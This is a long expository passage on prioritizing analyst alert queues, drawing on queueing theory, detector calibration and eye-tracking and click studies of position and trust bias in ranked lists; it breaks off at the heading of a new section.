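Detecting a mobile launcher is of little use once it has driven away, however certain the detection was. Suppose the value of a detection halves every 30 minutes. After about 48 minutes, a detection with a 90 percent chance of being true is worth less than a fresh one with a 30 percent chance. After three hours, it has lost 98 percent of its value, but a queue that keeps the original score still leaves it near the top.

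Urgency can also be a reason to move an alert up the queue. If alerts for a launcher and a new building are equally likely to be correct and equally valuable, and analysts will read both, they should read the launcher alert first because the building will still be there later. If they have time for only one, urgency is no reason to choose the launcher alert.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) compares queueing rules suited to different situations. The *cμ rule* (pronounced "c-mu") ranks items by the loss from the next moment of waiting, divided by average service time, and is optimal when losses build up at a steady, known rate. The *cμ/θ rule* ranks items by the total loss that service would still prevent, again divided by average service time. It is close to optimal in large systems where items may leave before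 anyone gets to them.

Both rules can fail when the future cost of waiting is uncertain. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check one post per period. An unreviewed text costs 2 in each of five periods. An unreviewed video costs 3 in its first period and then, with equal probability, either 0 or 6 in each of the next four. Both rules choose the new video because it has the higher immediate cost (3 against 2) and the higher expected total (15 against 10). Every text therefore goes unreviewed, at a cost of 10 per period.

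It is better to let the video wait one period and see what happens. Waiting always adds a loss of 3, but half the time the video turns out harmless and the reviewer can check a text instead. The average loss is 3 + 5, or 8 per period. The same reasoning could apply to a doubtful detection that can be confirmed or ruled out by another satellite pass within the hour, if an hour's delay does little harm.

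The researchers turned this into a rule for social media that multiplies the probability of a violation by recent views plus a capped prediction of future views. The cap keeps a post with a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue. In simulations, the rule saved 11 to 20 percent of reviewer hours compared with existing ways of ordering the queue. The view histories came from real YouTube videos, but the violation probabilities were synthetic. Two of the four researchers work at Meta. For launchers or intrusions, a team would first need to know how quickly a find loses value, which is harder to measure than views.

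### Merging the output of several detectors

If a detector's scores are all 15 percent too low, its own queue stays in the same order. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, multiplied every confidence score for a set of network alerts by 0.85, and none of the four rankings tested did any better or worse. (An IDS is an intrusion detection system.) The order of a merged queue can change, because it also ranks the detector's scores against those from other detectors.

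For example, a team might have time to review 200 alerts from two equally good detectors, one for launchers and one for ships. In each detector's list, the first hundred alerts include 40 true ones and the second hundred include 20. A fair merge takes the first hundred from each list, so analysts see 80 true alerts. But if the launcher detector is so overconfident that all its scores are above the ship detector's highest, all 200 reviews go to launcher alerts, and analysts see 60 true alerts, none of them ships.

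Testing each detector separately would not reveal the problem. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so inflating them all leaves it unchanged.

The usual remedy is *calibration*, which means adjusting a detector's scores so that, for example, about 70 percent of the alerts scored 0.7 are true. One common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, temperature scaling reduced calibration error for every model without changing any predicted label. The method makes scores comparable between detectors but can't improve a poor ordering of one detector's alerts.

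*Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) describes the same need in social media, where several classifiers contribute to a single "badness score" that decides which posts reviewers see. When a system learns from reviewed items, its own choices determine what it learns about. The study addresses this problem in one setting by making some choices at random. In our example, the team opens no ship alerts, so it collects no evidence that the ship detector deserves more reviews. Calibrating the detector would require labeled test images or a deliberate sample of alerts from below the cutoff.

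Without such data, a team can merge the two lists by rank, taking alerts from each in turn. This keeps inflated scores from pushing ship alerts down the queue, but it also gives a bad detector as many reviews as a good one. If the ship detector had only 5 true alerts in its first hundred, 200 reviews split evenly between the lists would find 45 true alerts, while 200 reviews of launcher alerts alone would find 60.

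A third method caps each alert's score based on the detector's record. Moran calculates a reliability figure for each type of attack from the detector's earlier performance, then uses the lower of that figure and the alert's own score. This lowers overconfident scores but creates ties. For example, two denial-of-service alerts with scores of 0.99 and 1.00 both became 0.80.

### Confidence, severity or both

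Many teams have no estimate of an alert's value, only a severity level that indicates how serious the alert would be if true. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) considered a similar choice in document search, between ranking by degree of relevance and by probability of relevance. They concluded that neither was adequate alone and that no single principle could replace both.

Analysts who review alerts in order of confidence find the most true alerts if the scores are accurate, and nobody has to decide how much each type is worth. But this order puts first whatever the detector recognizes most easily, which may be trivial. Severity order is easy to explain and still works when a detector's scores go wrong, but a false alarm can have a high severity too. In the DEDALE test by Uetz and colleagues, severity order was hardly better than random order.

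A queue can also be ordered by combining severity with the probability that an alert is true, and the order depends on how they are combined. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A critical alert has severity 1 but only a 1 percent chance of being true, while a moderate alert has severity 0.5 and a 50 percent chance. Averaging gives them 0.505 and 0.50, so the almost certainly false alert comes first. Multiplying gives 0.01 and 0.25, which puts the moderate alert first. Multiplying is the better rule if severity measures harm, so that a score of 1 means twice the harm of 0.5. Most severity levels are only ordered labels, however, so the product looks more precise than it is.

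Moran's method adds uncertainty about the severity itself:

priority = c + κ × σ × log₁₀(h)

Here c is the severity, a standard score from 0 to 10 multiplied by a factor for the target's importance. The uncertainty σ (sigma) ranges from a tenth of c for well-known attacks to half of c for new ones. The reliability h is the limited score described above. Since h is at most 1, its logarithm is zero or negative, so the second term can only lower the priority. A team can set κ (kappa) to 0 to rank by severity alone, or raise it to give more weight to reliability.

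With κ at 1, a well-known attack with severity 6 and reliability 0.5 gets a priority of 5.82. If its reliability falls to 0.05, its priority drops only to 5.22, whereas it would drop by 90% if priority were severity multiplied by reliability. The method therefore ranks alerts mostly by severity, with a correction for confidence.

Moran tested the new method on recorded network traffic, using a measure that rewards placing severe, real attacks near the top of the queue, where 1 is a perfect score. With a detector deliberately weakened until it caught only about a tenth of attacks, the first 100 alerts scored 0.004 when ordered by confidence, 0.82 by the weighted sum, 0.996 by the new method and 1 by severity alone. With the stronger detector, the new method scored higher than severity on the first ten alerts (1 against 0.95), but there was no statistically reliable difference between them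 over the first 500.

These results are good evidence against relying on confidence alone when a detector may have deteriorated, but weaker evidence for the new formula. They also overstate how well ranking by severity works, because the measure gives more credit for severe attacks. Severity could have scored 1 only if no false alarm ranked ahead of a real attack, and the DEDALE result shows that ranking by severity can do much worse on other data.

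The formula also lowers the scores of uncertain alerts. A new kind of attack with severity 6 and reliability 0.5 gets 5.10, compared with 5.82 for the familiar one, so analysts are less likely to reach it. Moran calls this risk-averse, but it mainly reduces the risk of spending time on a doubtful alert. A team more worried about missing something new would have reason to rank such alerts higher.

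## How far down a ranked list people look

The cutoff calculations assumed that analysts open every alert in turn until their time runs out. Real readers skip items, go back to earlier ones and often stop before they have to. The chance that a reader looks at the item in a given position is called the *examination probability* of that position. Most of the evidence about it comes from web search, where researchers have been recording people's eye movements for about two decades.

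### What eye tracking and clicks can show

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and calculates where on the screen they are pointed. The eyes rest on one spot, then jump to the next. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues define a *fixation* as a stable gaze of about 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which people take in most of what they read. The jumps last 40 to 50 milliseconds, probably too short to take in much. To study a list, researchers draw an invisible box, called an *area of interest*, around each item. Joachims, Granka and colleagues counted a result as viewed if at least one fixation fell inside its box.

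Eye tracking misses some looks. When participants clicked on the first result, the tracker had recorded a look at it only 91 percent of the time, and for the sixth result only 82 percent. People seldom click a link they haven't seen, so either the tracker was slightly off or the participants had read the link with their peripheral vision. A fixation also doesn't prove that anyone understood the text, and UX Magazine's *Eye Tracking and Web Usability* adds that people can shift their attention without moving their eyes.

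Clicks are much easier to collect, since every search engine logs them, but a missing click is ambiguous. Suppose a search engine shows a page in eighth position to 100 people and 5 click on it. The page appealed to 5 percent of the people who looked at it if all 100 did, but to 25 percent if only 20 did, and the click log is the same in both cases.

### Where searchers look

In the first phase of their study, published in 2007, Joachims and colleagues asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions, starting from Google. For half the questions, the students had to find a particular web page, and for the other half a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The researchers got usable eye-tracking data from 29 of the students.

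The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, usually within their first few fixations. Viewing fell faster after the second result, and again around the sixth or seventh, where most of them had to scroll to see more. Those who scrolled gave the remaining results on the page fairly equal attention. Few went beyond the tenth result, the last on the page.

Participants also looked at few results below the one they clicked. When they clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second 57 percent of the time, the third 30 percent and the sixth 4 percent.

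These figures can't separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. Google puts better results higher, so people might stop early because they have already found what they need. To separate them, Guan and Cutrell, in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank on Web Search*, gave 18 people twelve search tasks each. Each task came with a ready-made query and ten results from Microsoft's search engine. They placed the result that answered the task at position 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. The table shows how many people looked at that result and how many clicked on it during their first visit to the page.

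| Position of best result | Looked, finding a site | Clicked, finding a site | Looked, finding a fact | Clicked, finding a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 18 people, so one person more or less changes it by almost 6 points. The decline is still far too large to be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of task, the share of people who clicked on the best result fell from 84 percent when it was at position 1 to 11 percent when it was at position 8.

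Much of that fall came from people not looking at the best result. At position 1, 97 percent looked at it and 84 percent clicked on it. At position 8, only 39 percent looked. If those people had clicked at the same rate as those who looked at position 1, about 34 percent of all participants would have clicked, so not looking accounts for roughly 50 of the 73 points lost. The other 23 points come from people who saw the best result and passed over it.

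Participants did search harder when the top results were poor. They looked at 3.5 results on average when the best one was first and 6.1 when it was eighth, but most still gave up or clicked on something else before they reached the best result.

Both studies report averages, which can make reading look more orderly than it is. In *Users Versus Models*, Moffat, Thomas and Scholer tracked the gaze of 34 students and staff at the Australian National University from one result to the next. On average, people first reached each result later than the one above it, but an individual might look at results in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2. People most often moved down to the next result, but they also frequently moved back up or skipped over a result.

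The last result people looked at before leaving was most often the seventh, at the bottom of the screen, or the tenth, at the bottom of the page. The layout therefore created two stopping points unrelated to the quality of the results.

These studies define a look differently. Guan and Cutrell counted fixations of at least 100 milliseconds, while Moffat and colleagues accepted 75. Percentages shouldn't be compared closely across the studies, but all three found a decline down the list, and two found a break at the edge of the screen.

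Many search pages now open with a summary written by AI. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tested 36 people in November and December 2025 on replicas of Google pages with an AI summary above ten ordinary results. Each person did ten tasks with no time limit. Over the ten tasks, they spent an average of 340 seconds looking above the *fold*, the line below which a reader has to scroll, and 82 seconds looking below it. Individual fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both areas, so people spent more time above the fold because they looked there more often.

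The summary accounts for most of that fourfold difference. People spent about 27 seconds per page on it, compared with 15 on all ten results, even though the results contained 2.8 times as many words. Over ten pages, that leaves about 66 seconds for ordinary results above the fold (assuming the whole summary was above it, as its size suggests) and 82 seconds for those below. There were far fewer results above the fold, so each still got more time, but without the summary, the drop is much smaller than four to one.

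Attention within the list fell with rank, as in the older studies. The first result got 9 percent of viewing time and the tenth got 1 percent. Only 25 of the 36 participants appear in the figures for the tenth result, which suggests that the others never looked at it on any of the ten pages. Allawati and colleagues compare the 9 percent for the first result with 31 percent in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, where the page had no summary. The two studies also had different participants and pages, so the summary may not explain the whole gap.

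A place at the top doesn't guarantee attention. Allawati and colleagues cite a study by Buscher and colleagues in which people looked most at the first ordinary result, even though advertisements appeared above it. Allawati's team suspects that its own participants read the summary both because it came first and because it interested them.

### Models of reading down a list

The simplest model of a click has two steps. A person clicks on a result only after looking at it and finding it promising, so

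chance of a click = examination probability × appeal

where appeal is the chance that a person who looks at the result will click on it. In the *position-based model*, the examination probability depends only on position. If 40 percent of people look at position 6, a result there gets 40 percent of the clicks it would get if everyone saw it, whatever the results above it are like.

This gives a precise meaning to *position bias*, the effect of an item's place in a list on whether people look at it or choose it, apart from its merit. The position-based model can't explain why Guan and Cutrell's participants looked further when the top results were poor, however. The *cascade model* can. It assumes that people start at the top, consider each result in turn, click on the first one that appeals to them and never come back. A person therefore reaches a result only after rejecting everything above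 it. With r for appeal, as Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, write it,

chance of a click at position i = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose three results have appeals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, where appeal is the chance that someone who sees a result clicks on it. Half the people click on the first result and leave. Of the other half, 70 percent reject the second, so 35 percent of all people reach the third and 14 percent click on it. If the first result had an appeal of only 0.1, 63 percent would reach the third and 25 percent would click on it. The third result is the same in both cases, but it gets almost twice as many clicks when the first one is worse.

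In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) tested which account fits real behavior by altering the ranking of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. This let them compare clicks on the same result at different positions, which ordinary logs seldom allow. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. Neither a fixed decline in attention from rank to rank nor the idea that some users click indiscriminately on the first result explained the data well.

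It did less well near the bottom of the page. Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the assumption that everyone leaves after one click. People gathering information often click on several results. The *dependent click model* therefore adds λ (lambda), the chance that a person returns to the list after a click. A person moves on from a result with probability

1 − r + λr

because they either reject it or click on it and come back. With λ at 0, this is the cascade. In the first example above, a λ of 0.5 raises the share of people who reach the third result from 35 to 64 percent. With λ at 1, everyone reaches every result and position bias disappears.

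Guo and colleagues tested the model on 8.8 million searches from July 2008. The model predicted the position of the last click much better than a version in which everyone always returns to the list after clicking. So people do leave lists early after finding something, though not always after the first find.

The choice of model matters when clicks are used to correct a ranking. A correction based on a fixed examination probability for each position will be wrong for results below a very good one, because fewer people than usual get that far. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) object in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* that the usual correction methods assume the position-based model, although real clicks often follow the cascade model.

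A third approach assumes that the items themselves don't affect how far someone reads. *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Moffat and Zobel, 2008) models a reader who always looks at the first item and then continues from each item to the next with the same probability p. The reader reaches position i with probability p to the power i − 1, and reads 1 ÷ (1 − p) items on average.

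| Chance of continuing | Average number read | Reach rank 10 | Reach rank 20 | Reach rank 50 | Reach rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 39% | 14% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 20 | 63% | 38% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 91% | 83% | 61% | 37% |

If readers have a 95 percent chance of continuing past each item, only about 8 percent of them reach rank 50. The cascade model gives the same pattern when every item has the same appeal. If each item appeals to 5 percent of the readers who see it, the other 95 percent continue to the next one.

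A single value for p is hard to estimate. Moffat and colleagues estimated the chance that a person who had just looked at one result would look at another before leaving the page. Averaged by rank, this chance was about 75 percent and nearly constant. But when they fitted a single constant to all the looks in their data, they got 93 percent. The first figure implies about 4 looks per page and the second about 14. The gap probably comes from a statistical correction for small samples in the first calculation, which pulls estimates based on a few looks toward 50 percent. Both figures count repeated looks at the same result, so neither can be used directly in the table.

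The same data also show that the constant is only an average over very different people, whose estimated chance of continuing after the first result ranged from 57 to 99 percent. People also became less likely to continue as they found more useful pages. Before the test, they had estimated how many useful pages each kind of task would need. By the time someone had found that many, the odds of continuing had dropped by two thirds. A person who had been continuing 93 percent of the time would then continue about 82 percent of the time.

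### From a sharp cutoff to a gradual one

If K is 20 and analysts read strictly in order, alert 20 is certain to be read and alert 21 is certain not to be. With a constant chance of continuing, no position marks the end. Each alert has a slightly lower chance than the one above it, and the expected number of finds is a sum over the whole queue:

expected finds = sum over all positions of (examination probability × chance that the alert is true)

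This assumes that readers recognize every true alert they look at, and that whether they reach an alert doesn't depend on whether it is true. Moffat and Zobel's measure of search quality is essentially this sum divided by the average number of items read, which gives the number of true alerts found per item read.

Suppose the first 20 alerts in a queue each have a 50 percent chance of being true, the next 20 each have a 25 percent chance, and the rest each have a 10 percent chance. One analyst always reads exactly 20 alerts. Another has a 95 percent chance of continuing after each alert, and so also reads 20 on average.

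| Alerts | Chance true | Read, sharp cutoff | Found, sharp cutoff | Read, gradual cutoff | Found, gradual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| 21–40 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 41 and below | 10% | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 20 | 10 | 20 | 7.8 |

The second analyst does the same amount of reading but finds 2.2 fewer true alerts. On some days this analyst stops after 5 alerts and leaves good ones unread, and on others reads 60 and spends time on poor ones. The long days don't make up for the short ones, because alerts further down the list are less likely to be true. In any queue where the chance of a true alert falls with rank, randomly varying how far down an analyst reads lowers the average number of true alerts found.

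In return, the gradual cutoff gives every alert some chance of being read. The second analyst has a 23 percent chance of reading the alert at position 30, which the first analyst would never read. The second analyst would also leave the alert at position 10 unopened 37 percent of the time, so missing a true alert there doesn't necessarily point to a fault in the process, as it would under a sharp cutoff.

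### Stopping when satisfied and stopping when time runs out

Allawati and colleagues gave searchers unlimited time for each task, and Moffat and colleagues told theirs to spend as long as felt appropriate. Almost everyone who stopped did so because they had found enough or had given up on the list. An analyst who confirms an alert hasn't finished, because the next alert may be a different attack. In the dependent click model, λ should be close to 1 for an analyst, who comes back to the queue after nearly every alert. The analyst would then read the whole queue under the model, so the limit has to come from the time available.

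A time limit produces a much sharper cutoff than a constant chance of continuing. The four analysts in the example shift review 480 alerts on average. Even if their review times vary as widely as in the live-queue example, the number they finish will usually be within about 22 of that average. The table compares their chance of reaching a given position with that of a reader who has a constant chance of continuing and also reads 480 alerts on average.

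| Position in queue | Reached, time limit | Reached, constant chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | almost 100% | 61% |
| 450 | about 92% | 39% |
| 510 | about 9% | 35% |
| 960 | almost 0% | 14% |

Over hundreds of alerts, long and short reviews largely cancel out, so the time limit leaves only a narrow band of positions that analysts may or may not reach. They cancel out less when one analyst does slow investigations. An analyst who finishes 24 reviews on an average day could easily finish 19 or 29, so the uncertain band covers a much larger share of what that person reads.

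True alerts also reduce how far down the list an analyst gets, because they take longer to review. With the earlier times of 3 minutes for a false alert and 20 for a true one, an analyst with six hours reaches position 120 if every alert is false, but only position 63 if ten are true, a loss of almost six places per true alert.

In the cascade model, too, a good item near the top makes it less likely that anyone sees the items below, but the searcher stops there because they have found the answer and don't need the rest of the page. The analyst still needs the alerts at positions 64 to 120 and would have read them if somebody else had taken over the ten confirmed cases.

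Analysts may still stop because they are satisfied with what they have found. Someone who expects three real alerts a day and has found three by noon could ease off, as Moffat and colleagues' participants did when they had as many pages as they thought they needed. None of these experiments tested this in people paid to work through a queue. Paid analysts have duties and managers that student volunteers don't, but they also get tired and may have seen low-ranked alerts turn out to be false alarms for months.

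Alerts also take longer to review than search results. Allawati and colleagues' participants spent about 15 seconds per page on ten ranked results, or a second and a half each. Even the quick alert review in our example takes 3 minutes, 120 times as long. Web search results are therefore a better guide to how analysts scan the rows of an alert list than to how many alerts they will open. Screen breaks probably affect this scanning. If an analyst's console shows 25 alerts at a time, the 26th may get noticeably less attention than the 25th, even when their scores are almost identical.

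A team can measure how far down its own analysts look, because alert consoles usually log when somebody opens an alert. The team compares the queue at the start of each shift with the alerts analysts opened, then calculates the share opened at each position over several weeks. If analysts open nearly everything down to about position K and almost nothing below it, they are running out of time. A share that declines steadily from the top means that analysts are choosing among alerts or stopping early, and a sudden drop after every 25th row would suggest that the number of rows shown at once affects what they open. The log can't show whether an analyst read the row for an unopened alert and passed over it or never saw it, and click logs for search results have the same limitation.

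This comparison also corrects a weakness in recording only the last alert opened each shift. An analyst who jumps around may finish at position 600 after skipping 200 alerts above it. The effective cutoff would then look low even though alerts with much higher scores went unread.

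## Whether rank changes the judgment of an item that is seen

An analyst is more likely to open an alert that ranks high in the queue, and the rank could also affect what the analyst then decides. Suppose two alerts show equally blurry shapes, one at position 5 and the other at position 450. An analyst who opens both might confirm the first and dismiss the second because the detector scored the first higher. This part of position bias is called *trust bias*, and it comes from believing that a high rank is evidence of merit.

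The position-based model assumes that an item's appeal is the same everywhere in the list, so it leaves out trust bias, the tendency to judge an item more favorably when it is ranked higher. To separate trust bias from the effect of position on what people look at, researchers need either eye tracking or a second decision that people make only after opening an item.

### Swapping Google's first two results

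For the second phase of their study, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and gave them the same ten questions. Software between the students' browsers and Google controlled the order of the results. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything. Only 16 students produced usable eye-tracking data, so each group was very small.

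Separate judges then ranked the abstracts (the title, snippet and address of each result) by how promising they looked. The table shows the number of pages on which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Abstract the judges preferred | Google's order: first clicked | Google's order: second clicked | Swapped: first clicked | Swapped: second clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
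| Neither | 9 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

In the swapped order, students chose the better abstract 15 times out of 16 when it came first, but only 7 times out of 17 when it came second. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). However, the test treats every page as independent, and the same few students supplied many of the pages.

When the judges rated the two abstracts as equal, students still chose the first one 20 times out of 24. In the swapped order, they still chose the first over the second by 11 to 3, even though any advantage the judges had missed in the result Google had ranked first would then have favored the second.

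These counts fit a rough model in which first place multiplies the odds of a click by one factor and being the better abstract multiplies them by another. Over both orders, the counts were 34 to 2 when the first abstract was better and 15 to 9 when the second was, which gives a factor of about 5 for first place and 3 for quality. The model therefore predicts odds of about 5 to 1 for equally good abstracts, which matches the observed count of 20 to 4. With so few clicks, neither factor is precise, but first place probably raised the odds at least as much as being the better abstract did.

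Some of the first result's advantage came from students who clicked it without looking at the second. In the first phase, students had looked at the second result before 57 percent of clicks on the first, and at the first result before 76 percent of clicks on the second. If those rates held in the second phase, counting only clicks by students who had looked at both results reduces the first result's advantage from about fivefold to about fourfold.

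Joachims and colleagues suggest that the students trusted Google to put the better result first. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes another explanation, that people save mental effort by taking the first result that seems good enough. The clicks can't show which explanation is right, because students would click the same link in either case. The difference would matter in an alert queue, though. An analyst who has to decide on every alert saves no effort by favoring the top ones, but would still bring any trust in the ranking to each review.

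On the reversed pages, students only partly corrected for the bad order. They looked further down the page, and the average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have moved to 8.34 on a page of ten if they had clicked the same results in their new places, so they made about a quarter of the adjustment. Pan, Gay and colleagues reported in *In Google We Trust* (2007) that the students examined these pages more closely but still succeeded less often. Part of the shortfall must come from good results near the bottom that nobody looked at, so the reversed pages are weaker evidence about judgment than the swapped ones.

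### A replication with a different balance

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated the experiment with 25 students at a German university, using result pages prepared in advance and new questions, mostly about Hamburg. The result that Google ranked first got about 80 percent of first clicks when it was shown first, 55 percent when it was shown second and 50 percent when it was shown tenth.

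Even in last place, the best result got about half the clicks. Students spent an average of 38 seconds on the reversed pages, compared with 17 seconds on pages in the normal order. The researchers concluded that position influenced what students viewed more than relevance did, but had less influence on what they clicked.

However, position still affected clicks after controlling for relevance. The drop from 80 to 55 percent also fits trust bias, because the first two results on the swapped pages drew almost the same number of fixations. Moving the best result from second place to tenth lowered the figure by only about another 5 points, which suggests that being first matters more than being near the top.

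The researchers offer two reasons for the difference from 2007: people may have become better at searching, and most of these students were studying library science or a related field. A third reason may be that separate judges rated the results in 2007, whereas here the students rated them after finishing each search. A student who had just found the answer behind a link would naturally rate that link as relevant, which would make relevance look like a stronger cause of the click than it was. Each group had only about eight students, too few to treat the change as a trend.

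### When only one result is right

Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, found hardly any sign that rank affects judgment. They gave 24 students at desktop computers twelve factual questions, such as how many chapters *The Art of War* has. For ten of the questions, the first page had exactly one result that led to the answer, placed somewhere from rank 1 to rank 10. The other nine results shared words with the question but were obviously about something else.

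Students looked at the right result for at least a second on 120 of these 240 pages, and clicked it on 106 of those (88 percent). On another 75 pages, they looked at it for less than a fifth of a second or not at all, and clicked it on only one of them. Most students who missed the answer typed a new query.

Once students had looked at the right result for a second, its position made no clear difference to whether they clicked on it. They clicked on it about 70 percent of the time at position 1 and between 80 and 100 percent of the time at other positions. Each figure is based on an average of twelve students. Most students also didn't click on a wrong result just because it was ranked first. Each student saw one page with no right answer, and 22 of the 24 clicked on nothing there.

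The 88 percent probably overstates recognition, because people look longer at a result they are about to click. Counting every look of at least a fifth of a second lowers the figure to 80 percent. Some students habitually read almost the whole page while others rarely scrolled, so the figures for positions 8 to 10 come mostly from thorough readers. If thorough readers are also less swayed by rank, the comparison across positions would understate trust bias.

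Abualsaud and Smucker see no conflict with the earlier work. Joachims and colleagues' students often had to choose among several useful results, so rank could decide between results that seemed about equally good. When there was only one right answer, they had no such choice to make. The same difference may explain why Guan and Cutrell's participants sometimes saw the best result and passed over it, since the other nine results came from the search engine and some of them may have looked good too.

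An analyst's task is closer to the task with a single right answer, because confirming one alert doesn't mean rejecting another. But Abualsaud and Smucker chose results that were plainly right or wrong, and many alerts are less clear-cut.

### When rank is evidence

Doubtful alerts are also the ones where paying attention to rank can be reasonable. Beliefs about an alert should follow this rule:

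odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

Suppose 50 percent of alerts near the top of a queue are true and 10 percent near the bottom. An analyst sees a blurry shape that is three times as likely to appear if a launcher is there as if it isn't. The shape is 75 percent likely to be a launcher if the alert is near the top and 25 percent likely if it is near the bottom. An analyst who confirms anything above 50 percent will therefore confirm the alert near the top and dismiss the one near the bottom, although the two images are equally strong evidence.

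With a sharp image and a strength of 100, the figures are 99 and 92 percent, so the analyst confirms both. This would explain why rank swayed students choosing between similar abstracts but had no visible effect when one result was obviously right.

The reasoning is sound only if the detector's score reflects something the analyst can't see, such as last week's images of the same clearing. If the detector worked from the same picture, its score already accounts for the blurry shape. Half of the alerts with that score are true, so an analyst who starts from 50 percent and goes up to 75 percent because of the shape has counted it twice. Near the bottom of the queue, an analyst could make the same mistake by counting a faint outline against an alert that was already ranked low because of that outline.

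Some reliance on rank improves decisions, so only excess reliance is trust bias. Analysts seldom know what went into a score, so they can't tell how much weight to give it. This makes trust bias hard to define and measure.

### Hotels and papers in random order

Laboratory studies are small, but some companies and institutions have shown lists in random or nearly random order to large numbers of people. In these lists, higher items are no better on average, so any advantage they have must come from their position.

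Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analyzed 166,036 hotel searches made on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. About a third of them returned hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's own ranking. On the random lists, hotels in the first five positions were 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than similar hotels below position 20.

Position strongly affected which hotels people clicked on but had no detectable effect on whether they booked after clicking. Clicking opens a page with more pictures and customer reviews, where the shopper decides whether to book. About 7 percent of clicks on the random lists led to a booking, and the difference between the first five positions and those below 20 was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point.

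On Expedia's own ranking, by contrast, users who clicked on a hotel were more likely to book it if it ranked higher. The higher-ranked hotels were better, or at least better matches for the search. An alert queue's log poses the same problem for anyone looking for trust bias, because analysts will confirm more alerts near the top if the ranking is any good, whether or not the rank itself influences them.

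Ursu also tested why people click at the top. Expedia reserved positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 on most lists for a discount offer from an unnamed hotel. The offer pushes the next hotel down one line without changing its order among the named hotels, so the hotel should be slightly harder to reach but look no less promising. Shoppers clicked less on hotels that an offer had pushed down. Ursu concluded that low positions deter people because they take more effort to reach, and the version of *The Power of Rankings* published in 2018 puts the average effect of one position at $1.92, for hotels that cost about $160 a night. The test is good evidence that effort matters, but it doesn't rule out that shoppers also took a high position as a recommendation.

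Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit shoppers who looked at a random list and gave up. This omission affects the main result too. People who click on the 25th hotel may also have a stronger reason to click than people who click on the second. If so, bookings after a click should be more common further down the list, and a flat booking rate could hide a small benefit from a high position.

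*It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of order on more expert readers. It used the list of new working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, emails to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. The study covered two years of these emails, with about 20 papers in each. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, and was not significantly related to signs of quality such as a highly cited author.

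The first paper on the list nevertheless got 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations. These are differences on a logarithmic scale, so the exact increases are slightly larger. Views and downloads fell by about 1 percent with each step down the list. The last paper got roughly 16 percent more views than otherwise expected for its position.

Views and downloads of papers listed first in the NBER emails rose by almost the same proportion. If first place had also made readers think better of a paper, a larger share of those who opened its page should have downloaded it. There is no sign of that, which is consistent with the hotel results, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a modest effect. Subscribers also had little reason to trust the order, because it wasn't a ranking by merit. Feenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation for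 the advantage of first place is skimming by people who are short of time or get interrupted.

Expertise did little to reduce the effect of list order. Among subscribers with .edu addresses, mostly at American universities, the first paper listed got 28 percent more views and 26 percent more downloads. The 2015 version of *It's Good to be First* concluded that list placement can affect choices "even among expert searchers". Some of these subscribers were presumably students, and an economist skimming a Monday email reads less carefully than a referee. Still, they were reading about their own profession, and a nearly arbitrary order changed what they read and later cited.

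Physicists show the same pattern. arXiv announces new papers daily in order of submission, and some authors submit just after the deadline to appear first. In *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers announced first had a median citation count 83 percent higher. The boost was 44 percent for papers that landed there by accident, so roughly half of the raw advantage came from authors who aimed for the top, perhaps with papers they thought deserved it. A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers near the end of the day's list also gained readers and citations.

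Both studies show that specialists miss relevant work in their own field because of its position in a list, and that the loss is still measurable years later. The citations don't show that experts overrate what they find at the top, because a paper that more people open will collect more citations even if every reader judges it fairly.

### From searchers to analysts

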